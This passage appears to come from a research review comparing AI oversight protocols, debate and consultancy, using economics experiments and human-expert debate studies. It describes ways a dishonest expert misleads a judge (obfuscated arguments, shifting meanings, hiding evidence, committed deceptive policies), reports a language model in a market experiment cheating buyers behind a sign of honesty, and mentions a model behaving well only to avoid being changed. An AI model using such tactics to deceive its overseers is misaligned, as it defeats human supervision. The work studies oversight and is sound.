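Participants had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the AI changed their minds on the opening questions 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted its false claims trusted it no less on the fifth question. Across all four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points among participants who had been 90% confident in their original answer. It was only about one point among those who had been 50% confident, who more closely resemble a supervisor judging questions beyond their expertise.

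People also had trouble telling error from deceit. In the first experiment, the unhelpful adviser argued for wrong answers because it had been instructed to, not because it made mistakes. People who had this adviser rated both explanations about equally likely, giving instruction 5.9 out of 7 and mistakes 5.7.

Some features of the experiments probably made participants more trusting than a judge in an oversight experiment would be. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and the instructions described the AI only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct, whereas judges in assigned consultancy know the odds and the expert's incentives. The experiments also covered only five short conversations in one sitting, so they can't show what happens after months of use. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more reliable, because participants in the third experiment received the same instructions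 about the adviser either way.

### Should judges learn the correct answers?

Feedback after each round is the quickest way to teach judges which arguments to trust. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may come too late, depend on many other causes, or never come. An experiment that reveals the truth every few minutes therefore tests judges under unusually good conditions, which a real supervisor may not have.

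Feedback can also help a patient deceiver. In the third experiment, the helpful adviser gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one. It succeeded 67% of the time when participants had been told the earlier answers were correct, and 38% when they had not.

Fréchette notes that, on purely statistical grounds, the best design would give participants no feedback about one another, so that they couldn't influence each other, but that this could prevent them from learning. A reasonable compromise is to train judges with feedback and then withhold it while measuring the protocol. This is like a supervisor practising on solved problems before moving on to unsolved ones.

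Experts should still receive feedback when judges do not. Training a model on human ratings gives it information about which answers people accept, but the raters may never find out which answers were right. The experimenter can reproduce this imbalance by telling experts the judge's final probability after each round and telling judges nothing. If judges' accuracy falls over the rounds, experts are getting better at misleading them faster than they are learning to resist.

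Real supervisors may be able to check answers occasionally. If they verify one answer in ten at random, an expert who always lies has a 34% chance of being caught within four rounds and a 90% chance within 22, but an expert who lies only once, when the stakes are highest, has a 10% chance of being caught. An experiment with random checks should therefore include a round with higher stakes than the others, and should test whether a higher chance of a check in that round deters the lie.

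## What have economists learned about experts with a stake in the answer?

Patients take advice from surgeons who earn more by operating, and courts hear witnesses hired by one side. Economists have modelled such advice since the early 1980s and have tested the models in experiments with paid participants. Few of these experiments were designed with AI in mind, and most limited the expert to a number, a price or a choice between two letters. But as in consultancy and debate, a better informed party with something to gain advises a less informed one who must decide.

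### Claims and evidence

Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what happens when the expert can't prove anything. A sender knows a number and can say anything about it without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. A receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants the action to be somewhat higher than the number.

Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the sender wants an action 10 above it. The receiver can't believe exact reports, because a sender who saw 40 would then report 50. But the sender can credibly say whether the number is below or above 30. The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A sender who saw exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 away from both actions. Senders with lower numbers prefer 15 and those with higher numbers prefer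 65, so no sender gains by naming the wrong range.

If the sender wants an action b above the number, the line between the two ranges falls at 50 − 2b. Once b reaches 25, the line reaches zero and the sender's message carries no information. A consultant who earns more whenever the judge believes the assigned answer has a much larger conflict of interest than this, because the consultant wants the same thing whatever the truth is.

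Milgrom (1981) considered evidence that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Suppose a seller has a certificate grading a product from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and a buyer pays whatever she expects the grade to be. A seller with a 5 shows the certificate. Silence then means a grade from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so sellers with a 3 or a 4 also do better by showing theirs. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so a seller with a 2 shows it too. Only a seller with a 1 gains nothing by showing it, so the buyer should treat silence as a 1. This works only if the buyer knows the seller has a certificate.

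Arguments combine evidence with cheap talk. In a debate about a story hidden from the judge, a marked quotation is evidence, but a debater's account of what it means is cheap talk unless the judge can check it.

### Senders who reveal too much

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested the first model with a hidden number that could take five values. Average earnings were close to the theory's predictions. But senders' messages revealed more about the number, and receivers relied on them more, than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

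Later experiments have mostly found the same. According to *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, 25 years of evidence supports the prediction that people transmit less information as their interests diverge, but gives little support to the prediction that senders will name only broad ranges. Senders tend instead to state a number higher than the true one. If most senders add 2, a receiver who hears 7 can guess that the true number is 5, so consistent exaggeration reveals more than a well-chosen vague statement would.

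Lafky, Lai and Lim describe two kinds of explanation. Senders may have preferences beyond money, such as a dislike of lying, or they may start from the truth and think only a step or two ahead about how receivers will react. *Cheap Talk Games* offers some evidence for limited thinking. The same Taiwanese participants played a version with five possible states and a simpler one with three, and they behaved more as the theory predicts in the simpler one. If an easier game makes senders more strategic, then they revealed some of the extra information because a good lie was hard to work out. Judges who do well against human liars may be benefiting from that difficulty, and they would lose the benefit against a more capable expert.

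### Too much trust in silence

People also depart from Milgrom's prediction, but here the mistake favours the sender. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more.

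If the buyer in the certificate example treats silence as a 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 profit by staying silent, and she overpays them by 1 on average. A judge in consultancy can make the same mistake by asking whether the consultant's quotations support the answer without asking why the consultant chose only those. Withholding feedback while measuring a protocol makes an experiment more realistic, and may also make this mistake more common.

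### Deciding in advance how to mislead

In both models, the sender decides what to say after learning the truth. A sender who can instead commit to a policy beforehand, and let the receiver know it, may be able to mislead more successfully. Suppose a judge thinks A and B equally likely and will accept B only if at least 75% sure of it. The sender wants B accepted. The sender commits to recommending B whenever B is correct and one-third of the time when it is not. After hearing the recommendation, the judge's probability for B is

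0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75,

which is just enough. The judge accepts B two-thirds of the time, although it is correct only half the time. If the judge demands 90% instead, the sender can recommend a false B only one-ninth of the time. Without commitment the scheme collapses, because the sender would recommend B every time and the judge would stop listening.

Fréchette (2017) reports an experiment that varied the degree of commitment and whether senders could lie. Senders gave more information to more demanding receivers. They also learned to exploit commitment, and receivers learned to react to it. Commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information. Participants conveyed more than theory predicts when information was verifiable and less when it was not. The overcommunication found in ordinary cheap talk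 therefore does not extend to every game with unverifiable messages.

A trained model resembles the committed sender more than a human witness does, because training shapes its responses before it sees the question. Raising the standard of proof could therefore make the model more informative, provided the developer trains it against judges who apply that standard. The judge also needs to know roughly how often the model misleads, which a developer can measure only on questions with known answers.

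### Two experts with opposite interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed that even an unsophisticated decision maker can reach a fully informed decision if the competing experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. Each side produces the evidence that the other would rather hide, so the decision maker doesn't have to notice what is missing. The hope behind debate is similar. The result depends on the experts having evidence that they can show.

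Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested the effect of opposing experts with and without such evidence. The participants were 324 students at a large public university. They had 60 seconds to solve each two-choice problem from the SAT, a US college entrance test, and gained 50 cents for a right answer or lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, two randomly chosen students saw the correct answer and each reported "a" or "b" to the rest. One of them gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't. The other had the opposite payoffs. Everyone knew these rules, but listeners didn't know which expert gained from their right answers. The experimenters drew new experts for each problem, which kept reputations from forming.

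Boudreau and McCubbins then added penalties for lying, or checks that replaced false reports with true ones before anyone heard them. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons over three rounds, and listeners read the transcript.

| Condition | Experts more truthful than under competition alone? | Listeners better than the control group? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | No, on average |
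| $1, $5 or $15 penalty for any lie | Yes | Yes |
| 50% or 100% chance of a check, no penalty | No | Yes |
| Same checks, with $1 or $2 penalty if caught | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange of reasons | No | Yes |

The paper's abstract is more favourable to competition than the first row, because listeners did improve when both experts told the truth. The experts rarely both lied, so listeners could safely follow them when they agreed. Assigned debate rules out this benefit because the debaters must disagree. The judge learns nothing from their answers alone, so any improvement has to come from the arguments that follow.

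When the experts exchanged reasons, listeners made better decisions, even though the expert on their side always told the truth and the other always lied. The reasons must have helped, presumably because a good reason lets students check an answer they couldn't have found alone in a minute. This is the most encouraging result for debate in the older literature. But Boudreau and McCubbins didn't test a single expert giving reasons, so we can't tell how much the opponent contributed. The experts also chose their reasons from a short list of correct and incorrect ones, which left less room for inventive deception than free argument does.

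The small penalties deterred more lying than the payoffs would predict. An opposed expert gained $1 by turning a listener from a right answer to a wrong one, because the expert's payoff changed from −50 cents to +50 cents. With the usual 11 listeners, a lie could gain at most $11, so a $15 penalty made lying unprofitable. A $1 penalty should have deterred only lies that would mislead at most one listener. Yet Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant difference in truthfulness between the $1, $5 and $15 penalties. Perhaps the experts expected their lies to mislead very few listeners, or perhaps they disliked lying and needed only a small reason to stop.

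*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reanalysed the same experiments to see who benefits from competing experts. It compared students by their SAT mathematics scores, which ranged from 450 to a perfect 800. With competition alone, weaker students did worse than stronger ones. Exchanging reasons closed that gap, as did penalties and checks. But students who read the reasons still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones. The reasons were therefore less effective on questions that are hard for the judge, which is where oversight most needs help.

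### When competition without evidence helps

Two biased senders can reveal the truth through cheap talk alone if each can be trusted about a different part of it. Suppose a builder who is biased only about materials and an architect who is biased only about layout advise a client on a house. The client can listen to the architect on materials and the builder on layout. In laboratory experiments, receivers with two such senders identified the truth significantly more often than receivers with one. They did less well when the honest outcome depended on the receiver holding implausible beliefs about why the two messages conflicted.

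Competition did worse in Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, where two senders reported on a single number to a receiver who didn't know either sender's bias. Both senders exaggerated from the start and did so more over time. Communication broke down, a decline that would not have been visible in a short experiment.

Assigned debaters want opposite verdicts, and their reward depends only on the verdict, so they differ from the builder and the architect. The judge also knows each debater's goal, because the rules make it public, whereas in Minozzi and Woon's game the experts' goals were uncertain. But knowing the goals doesn't make cheap talk informative unless the honest debater also has evidence against the false answer and can demonstrate it.

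### Who knows about the hidden fact?

Legal systems have long differed on whether the parties or the judge should control the search for facts. In adversarial procedure, common in English-speaking countries, the parties present their evidence to a largely passive judge. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation. Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared the two over several years of experiments. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled how the facts came out, and a referee only listened and decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee questioned the parties, who served only as witnesses.

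The party who deserved to lose held a discrediting fact, and whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure worked better depended on what the other party knew about it. When the other party knew nothing, the inquisitorial procedure revealed hidden facts more often and led to more accurate decisions. An opponent who doesn't know what to look for can't expose the fact, but a referee who can question everyone may come across it. When the other party had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

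By this standard, most debate experiments have tested debate under favorable conditions. When both debaters have read the whole story, the honest one has far more than a clue. Two copies of the same AI model would also know mostly the same things, which is a reason to use copies as opponents. Debate would lose this advantage if the dishonest expert had private information, such as the result of a test that only it had run. Letting the judge question both debaters would combine the two procedures. Consultancy offers less than the inquisitorial procedure, because the judge can question only one expert, while the inquisitorial referee could question two opposed witnesses.

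Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied cases in which nobody revealed the decisive fact. They found that referees in adversarial proceedings were more inclined than those in inquisitorial ones to split the disputed sum equally. Referees also did not draw the conclusions from silence that one prominent theory predicts. A debate judge who reports 50% after hearing two plausible cases is behaving similarly, avoiding a large error but gaining nothing from the second expert.

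The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* notes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in scientific evidence. Mock jurors who read a trial transcript with an opposing expert became sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of noticing the errors in the flawed part. An experiment on debate should therefore check whether judges lose more confidence in false answers than in true ones.

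### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A car owner who doesn't understand engines has to rely on a mechanic to both find and fix a fault. Economists call such services credence goods, because even afterwards the buyer may not know whether the work was necessary. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used a standard credence goods market to compare human experts with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version).

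Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and earns 10 if an expert solves it. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Four experts post prices for the two treatments, and each of four buyers either picks an expert or earns 1.6 by staying away. The expert then diagnoses the problem perfectly, chooses a treatment and charges one of the posted prices.

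Erlei used three conditions. With no rule, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, the expert must charge for the treatment actually provided, but the buyer still can't tell whether it was the right one. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may overcharge.

With no rule, a selfish expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so the buyer expects to earn 5 minus that price and should stay away if the price is above 3. Human experts were more honest. Between 15% and 20% chose to overcharge, though about 30% planned to cheat at least one buyer in some way. About two-thirds of buyers approached a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% when the expert was a model instructed to maximize its earnings. Under liability, about 78% of buyers approached the expert,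 whether it was a human or a model.

The figures below are total earnings for groups of four buyers and four experts. If all four buyers had stayed away, they would have earned 6.4 in total. Erlei gave one version of the model only the instructions and another the instructions plus 300 records of human buyers' choices.

| Rule | Human experts: buyers / experts | Model, instructions only: buyers / experts | Model with human records: buyers / experts |
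|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 | −0.3 / 9.3 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 / 3.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| Liability | 10.1 / 5.2 | 7.6 / 12.4 | 7.6 / 12.3 |

Without liability, buyers would have been better off if none of them had approached the model. The second row shows that a model can display a sign of honesty without being honest. The model with human records charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, making a profit of 2 either way. Buyers can infer from equal profits that the expert has nothing to gain from choosing the wrong treatment, and 67% of them approached the model, about as many as approached human experts. The model then gave everyone the cheap treatment.

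### Changing the model's goal

Erlei also ran markets in which models played both experts and buyers, and varied one sentence in the experts' prompts. Erlei told one group of experts to maximize their own payoff, a second to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and a third to maximize the total payoff of both. A fourth group got no goal.

With no market rule, the selfish experts planned to cheat, and those without a goal often did too, while the other two groups mostly planned honest treatment. The model buyers couldn't see the experts' goals and all of them stayed away, so the honest plans helped no one. The buyers also stayed away under verifiability, but under liability every buyer approached an expert.

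Prompting the model with benevolent-sounding goals also had different effects under different rules. Under liability, experts with the fairness goal charged the honest price 98% of the time, while those with the total-payoff goal overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging moves money from buyer to expert without changing the total, so it doesn't conflict with the total-payoff goal. Buyers earned 15.7 per group with the fairness experts, 12 with the selfish ones and 8.6 with those maximizing the total. An experimenter who had tested the total-payoff goal only under verifiability, where it produced consistently honest treatment, would have expected honesty under liability too.

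In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and, in some versions, choose its goal. Most delegated, and by far the most popular goals were maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the expert's own earnings. When buyers could see the chosen goal, experts who chose the total payoff drew buyers away from selfish ones, and the market did better than the all-human one. This gain disappeared when the goals were hidden.

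This depends on the stated goal being the real one. In Erlei's market, the expert's prompt contained the goal that buyers saw. A supervisor who reads a developer's description of a model learns what the developer intended, but training may have produced something else. Liability has a similar limitation as a model for oversight, because it worked by guaranteeing that the buyer's problem would be solved, and nobody can enforce that guarantee when the answers can't be checked.

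### From letters and prices to arguments

Several of these results depend on the incentives and on who knows what, so they should hold for arguments too. An expert's bare claim is not evidence if the expert would make it whether or not it was true. An opponent helps when it knows what the other side is hiding and can prove it. Judges are too trusting when an expert withholds information, and this may be worse with arguments, because a buyer can see that a certificate is missing, but a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which passages a consultant left out.

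The amounts are less likely to carry over to AI models. Human senders gave away information through habit, reluctance to lie and limited foresight, and small fines were enough to make them honest. A model trained to persuade judges may not share these traits. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another part of the British institute's research agenda, points out that, unlike in most economic models, a developer can change the sender's goals in response to its earlier actions. A model that knows this may behave well to avoid being changed, and a fine in a one-off game doesn't test for that.

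Cheap-talk games with simple messages also leave out persuasion. A false "b" looks the same as a true "b", so the liar can't be more eloquent than the honest expert. In a debate, the false case may be clearer, longer or better organized than the true one, or questioning may expose its flaws. Debate rests on the assumption that true answers are easier to defend, and testing that assumption requires experts who can argue in their own words.

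## What did debates between human experts show?

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and New York University (NYU) held debates in which people took every role. At OpenAI, dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. In two NYU studies, reading both sides' arguments did not help judges. In a third, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy.

### Physics problems and evasive debaters

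Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people who knew physics debate the answers to questions in front of judges who did not. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating cube displaces its own weight in water. In an interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast (Filan, 2021), Barnes described this work as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models, and thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it.

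The team had first planned something closer to a standard experiment. Crowd workers would judge many debates, and the team would compare them with workers who had seen nothing or only a single explanation of a right or wrong answer (a short consultancy). The team dropped this plan partly because debates went wrong even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Instead, they set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and rewrote the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way around them. This method finds flaws quickly, since one trick that works reliably is enough to reject a rule, but it does not show how much each new rule helped.

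The early debates were free exchanges of short typed statements, and dishonest debaters won them by being slippery. When the opponent asked an awkward question, they called it too vague to answer and asked one of their own. They also liked to speak first and break the problem down in a misleading way, so that a series of true claims could lead to the wrong answer.

The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater states an answer with a few supporting claims and may object to the other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed claim, which the debaters again support with smaller claims. This continues until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

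### Cross-examination

Looking at one claim at a time let dishonest debaters change what their words meant between rounds. Suppose a debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three primes are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. The debater has counted 5 twice, but the judge is looking at only one of the counts.

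In this case the opponent can easily explain the trick. Explaining a trick was much harder in the physics debates, where debaters had about 250 characters to explain unfamiliar ideas. In an argument about a melting iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean that of the ice alone or of the ice and the air inside it, and the dishonest debater chose whichever meaning suited the claim in dispute.

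Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from the moment the debater made the claim. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second claim is false, because only 7 remains. If it says 5 is included, the two counts overlap and don't add up to five primes. If several copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes told Filan that this rule was one of the things that made the team's version of debate seem a lot more promising.

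Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can rewind the debate to the point where the ambiguous term first came up. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep rewinding. In the other, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question. That gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, but an answer may be inconsistent only because the notes were poor.

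### Arguments with one hidden flaw

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes and Christiano's team found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side knows where the mistake is. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a standard test shows that a large number is not prime, but neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and has to pick one to dispute.

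The same trick works for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater then supports each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds of this, the argument rests on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to dispute in every round reaches the false claim with probability

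(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be as long as dishonest ones. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and almost every step that anyone checks turns out to be correct. A judge might learn to suspect the argument about factors, since finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But the team believed they could build convincing arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

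The team concluded that when an argument is too long to search for mistakes, debaters may be unable to establish its conclusion unless the argument would still hold with a few mistakes in it. Prover-estimator debate is designed to solve this problem.

### Arguments that did not help readers

The NYU researchers chose questions about short stories. A judge could understand the answers but would need about 20 minutes of reading to find them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question, writers produced one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds with the story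 to choose between the answers. They saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

This design has several features that economists value. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each right answer, which gave them a financial reason to be accurate. They worked under all three conditions in a random, balanced order and never saw the same question twice. Parrish and colleagues grouped the questions by how they had chosen the wrong answer. In the largest group, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way in the other two groups, so quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further.

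Writers were paid less evenly, earning 10 cents for each judge who chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for each judge who chose a wrong one. Parrish and colleagues paid more for wrong answers because those are harder to defend. They didn't tell writers which answers were right, but writers had read the stories and could usually tell, so they had more reason to polish the misleading arguments.

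Judges also favored longer arguments, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Every ten extra words raised the share of judges choosing an argument's answer by 1.2 percentage points. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some of them after being misled. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) added that readers with unlimited time and no arguments get about 90% of these questions right, so the judges had plenty of room to improve.

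One possible explanation was that nobody had answered the misleading arguments. The group next hired ten writers to rebut them (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the more accurate half, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could also abstain. At first the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than about 60% sure, but judges rarely did it. Some said they didn't like to appear indecisive, so the bonus was too small to outweigh that concern. The researchers then raised the threshold to about 75% and told judges that abstaining was part of the task.

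The figures below show the judges' decisions after the rebuttals.

| Incentive to abstain | What judges saw with the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either incentive, and poor quality doesn't obviously explain why. When the researchers rated a sample from 1 to 10, the rebuttals averaged 7.9 for right answers and 7.1 for wrong ones, and most addressed the argument they were meant to rebut.

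A more likely reason is that judges could search the story themselves and use the quotations to decide where to look, which left little for an argument to add. This agrees with the later finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps less when judges can see the passage. Judges also couldn't ask the writers questions, and the writers knew the exchange would end after one rebuttal, so they never had to defend a misleading claim under further questioning.

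Some of the questions were also unsuitable for debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when a question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers were defensible, though one was better. In a reply to Bowman, Barnes described a similar difficulty in her own trials with stories. Debaters often couldn't say why they thought a passage implied something, because their impression came from its style and choice of words. Sometimes the evidence was ten quotations that each meant little alone, and the honest debater had to persuade the judge that together they supported the answer.

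Bowman took the first result as only very slight evidence against debate. In a reply to the same post, Christiano said he strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and that his view would change considerably if they couldn't.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues, also at NYU, ran those longer debates in 2023. Judges saw the story only through the experts' quotations. They could ask questions after each round and decided when the debate ended, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal.

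Of the 19 participants, twelve were undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that a dishonest debater could not build a story around the honest one's case, and then took turns. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Consultants had twice as much space, which kept the amount of text per round the same. After each round, the judge gave each answer a probability, which the experts could see.

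The participants completed 413 sessions. The experts in 163 of these were AI models, and the rest, with human experts, came out as follows.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story quoted by the end | 3.5% | 5.8% |
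| Information gained per round, in bits | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but judges learned much less from the consultants' quotations. One side's quotations are weak evidence if the judge doesn't know what that side left out.

Judges' calibration error, the average gap between how confident they were and how often they were right, was about 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be too cautious in debate and too confident in consultancy. Above 90%, they were too confident in both. In debates where judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

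Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If about half of the consultants were honest, as the design intended, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. In debate, the dishonest side won 16% of the time and the honest side 84%. Adding an opponent therefore improved accuracy by reducing the dishonest expert's success rate from 40% to 16%, although the honest expert's success rate also fell by about four percentage points.

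The researchers picked out one question, which came up in both protocols, because it showed the contrast so clearly. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, which was the right answer, or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

In the first round, the honest debater quoted the Cubans' complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them, and the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge's probability for the right answer fell to 30%. It rose to 60% after the honest debater gave evidence in the second round that the Russian was Pashkov, but the judge still wanted to know how he had framed them. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves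 the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the probability rose to 99%.

The consultant in the other session defended the wrong answer with the same remark about the United States. The judge asked what a dishonest person would quote to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested but left out the planted invoice. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but the invoice scene was in the middle. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting that some evidence might be hidden.

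### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every session with human experts in which the judge chose wrongly, and recorded what had gone wrong. Their percentages imply that there were 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies. A session could have several faults, and these were the most important.

| Fault | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
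| Honest expert failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The question or its official answer was wrong | 13% | 4% |

This pattern made the researchers hopeful about debate. Many mistakes in debate came from honest debaters who argued badly or judges who were careless, and practice should reduce both. The rules could also require another round when a judge wants to stop early or has just changed their mind. The most common mistake in consultancy came from experts who hid evidence well, and more skilled experts would hide it even better.

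This conclusion is plausible, but the method is biased towards it. The researchers looked only at sessions that the judge got wrong, where they could see which evidence the honest debater had missed. They didn't check whether dishonest debaters had similar lapses in the roughly 130 debates that the judge got right. If those debaters had also missed their best arguments in half the cases, practice would help both sides, and accuracy might not rise. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that missed lies are hard to identify because someone has to invent a better lie and guess whether it would have worked.

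Judges in consultancy got better at asking for evidence. In feedback sessions, participants advised each other to request particular lines, including some from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, and to challenge the consultant with a possible argument for the other answer. They also advised dishonest consultants to seem cooperative. If judges had practised these questioning techniques from the beginning, they might have done better in consultancy, which would have reduced debate's advantage.

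### How firm is the ten-point difference?

The percentages imply that judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, or 80.4% of the time overall. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (0.844 − 0.740) / √(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) ≈ 2.02,

which gives the reported p = 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points. If one more debate judge had chosen wrongly, p would have been about 0.06. The data therefore favour debate but say little about how large its advantage is.

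The test also treats the sessions as independent, which they were not. The same 19 people served as judges and debaters throughout. Usually only two or three read a given story, and they debated several questions about it in front of different judges, so one persuasive reader could affect several results.

Michael and colleagues checked for this in two ways. If some stories were much easier to judge than others, judgments about the same story should vary less than judgments in general. They didn't, but with an average of fewer than three debates per story, the check could easily have missed a difference. The researchers also fitted a model that allowed judges to differ in skill. By its estimates, a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy. This gap is nearly the same as in the raw figures, and it only just remained statistically significant. The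 model did not include the experts' skill or the session date.

The researchers didn't assign sessions to the two protocols at random, and debate sessions began several months before consultancy sessions, so timing could affect the comparison. Comparing only sessions from June 2023 onward, when consultancy began, would reduce this problem but leave fewer debates to compare.

The six participants from the research team may also have biased the results in favor of debate. Judges always knew which protocol they were using, and a researcher who hopes that debate will work may read debates more carefully without meaning to. The two judges who got all 36 of their human debates right were both on the team. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%. This is not a fair estimate of the protocol's accuracy, because dropping the best performers always lowers an average, and the same two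 people may have done just as well in consultancy.

In the earlier NYU studies, quotations helped readers but arguments did not. A judge in a debate sees quotations chosen by both sides, so some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from this fuller selection of evidence rather than from the debaters' arguments. Testing this would require a third group of judges, missing here, who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. If they were also right 84% of the time, a supervisor could skip the debate and ask two opposed experts for evidence.

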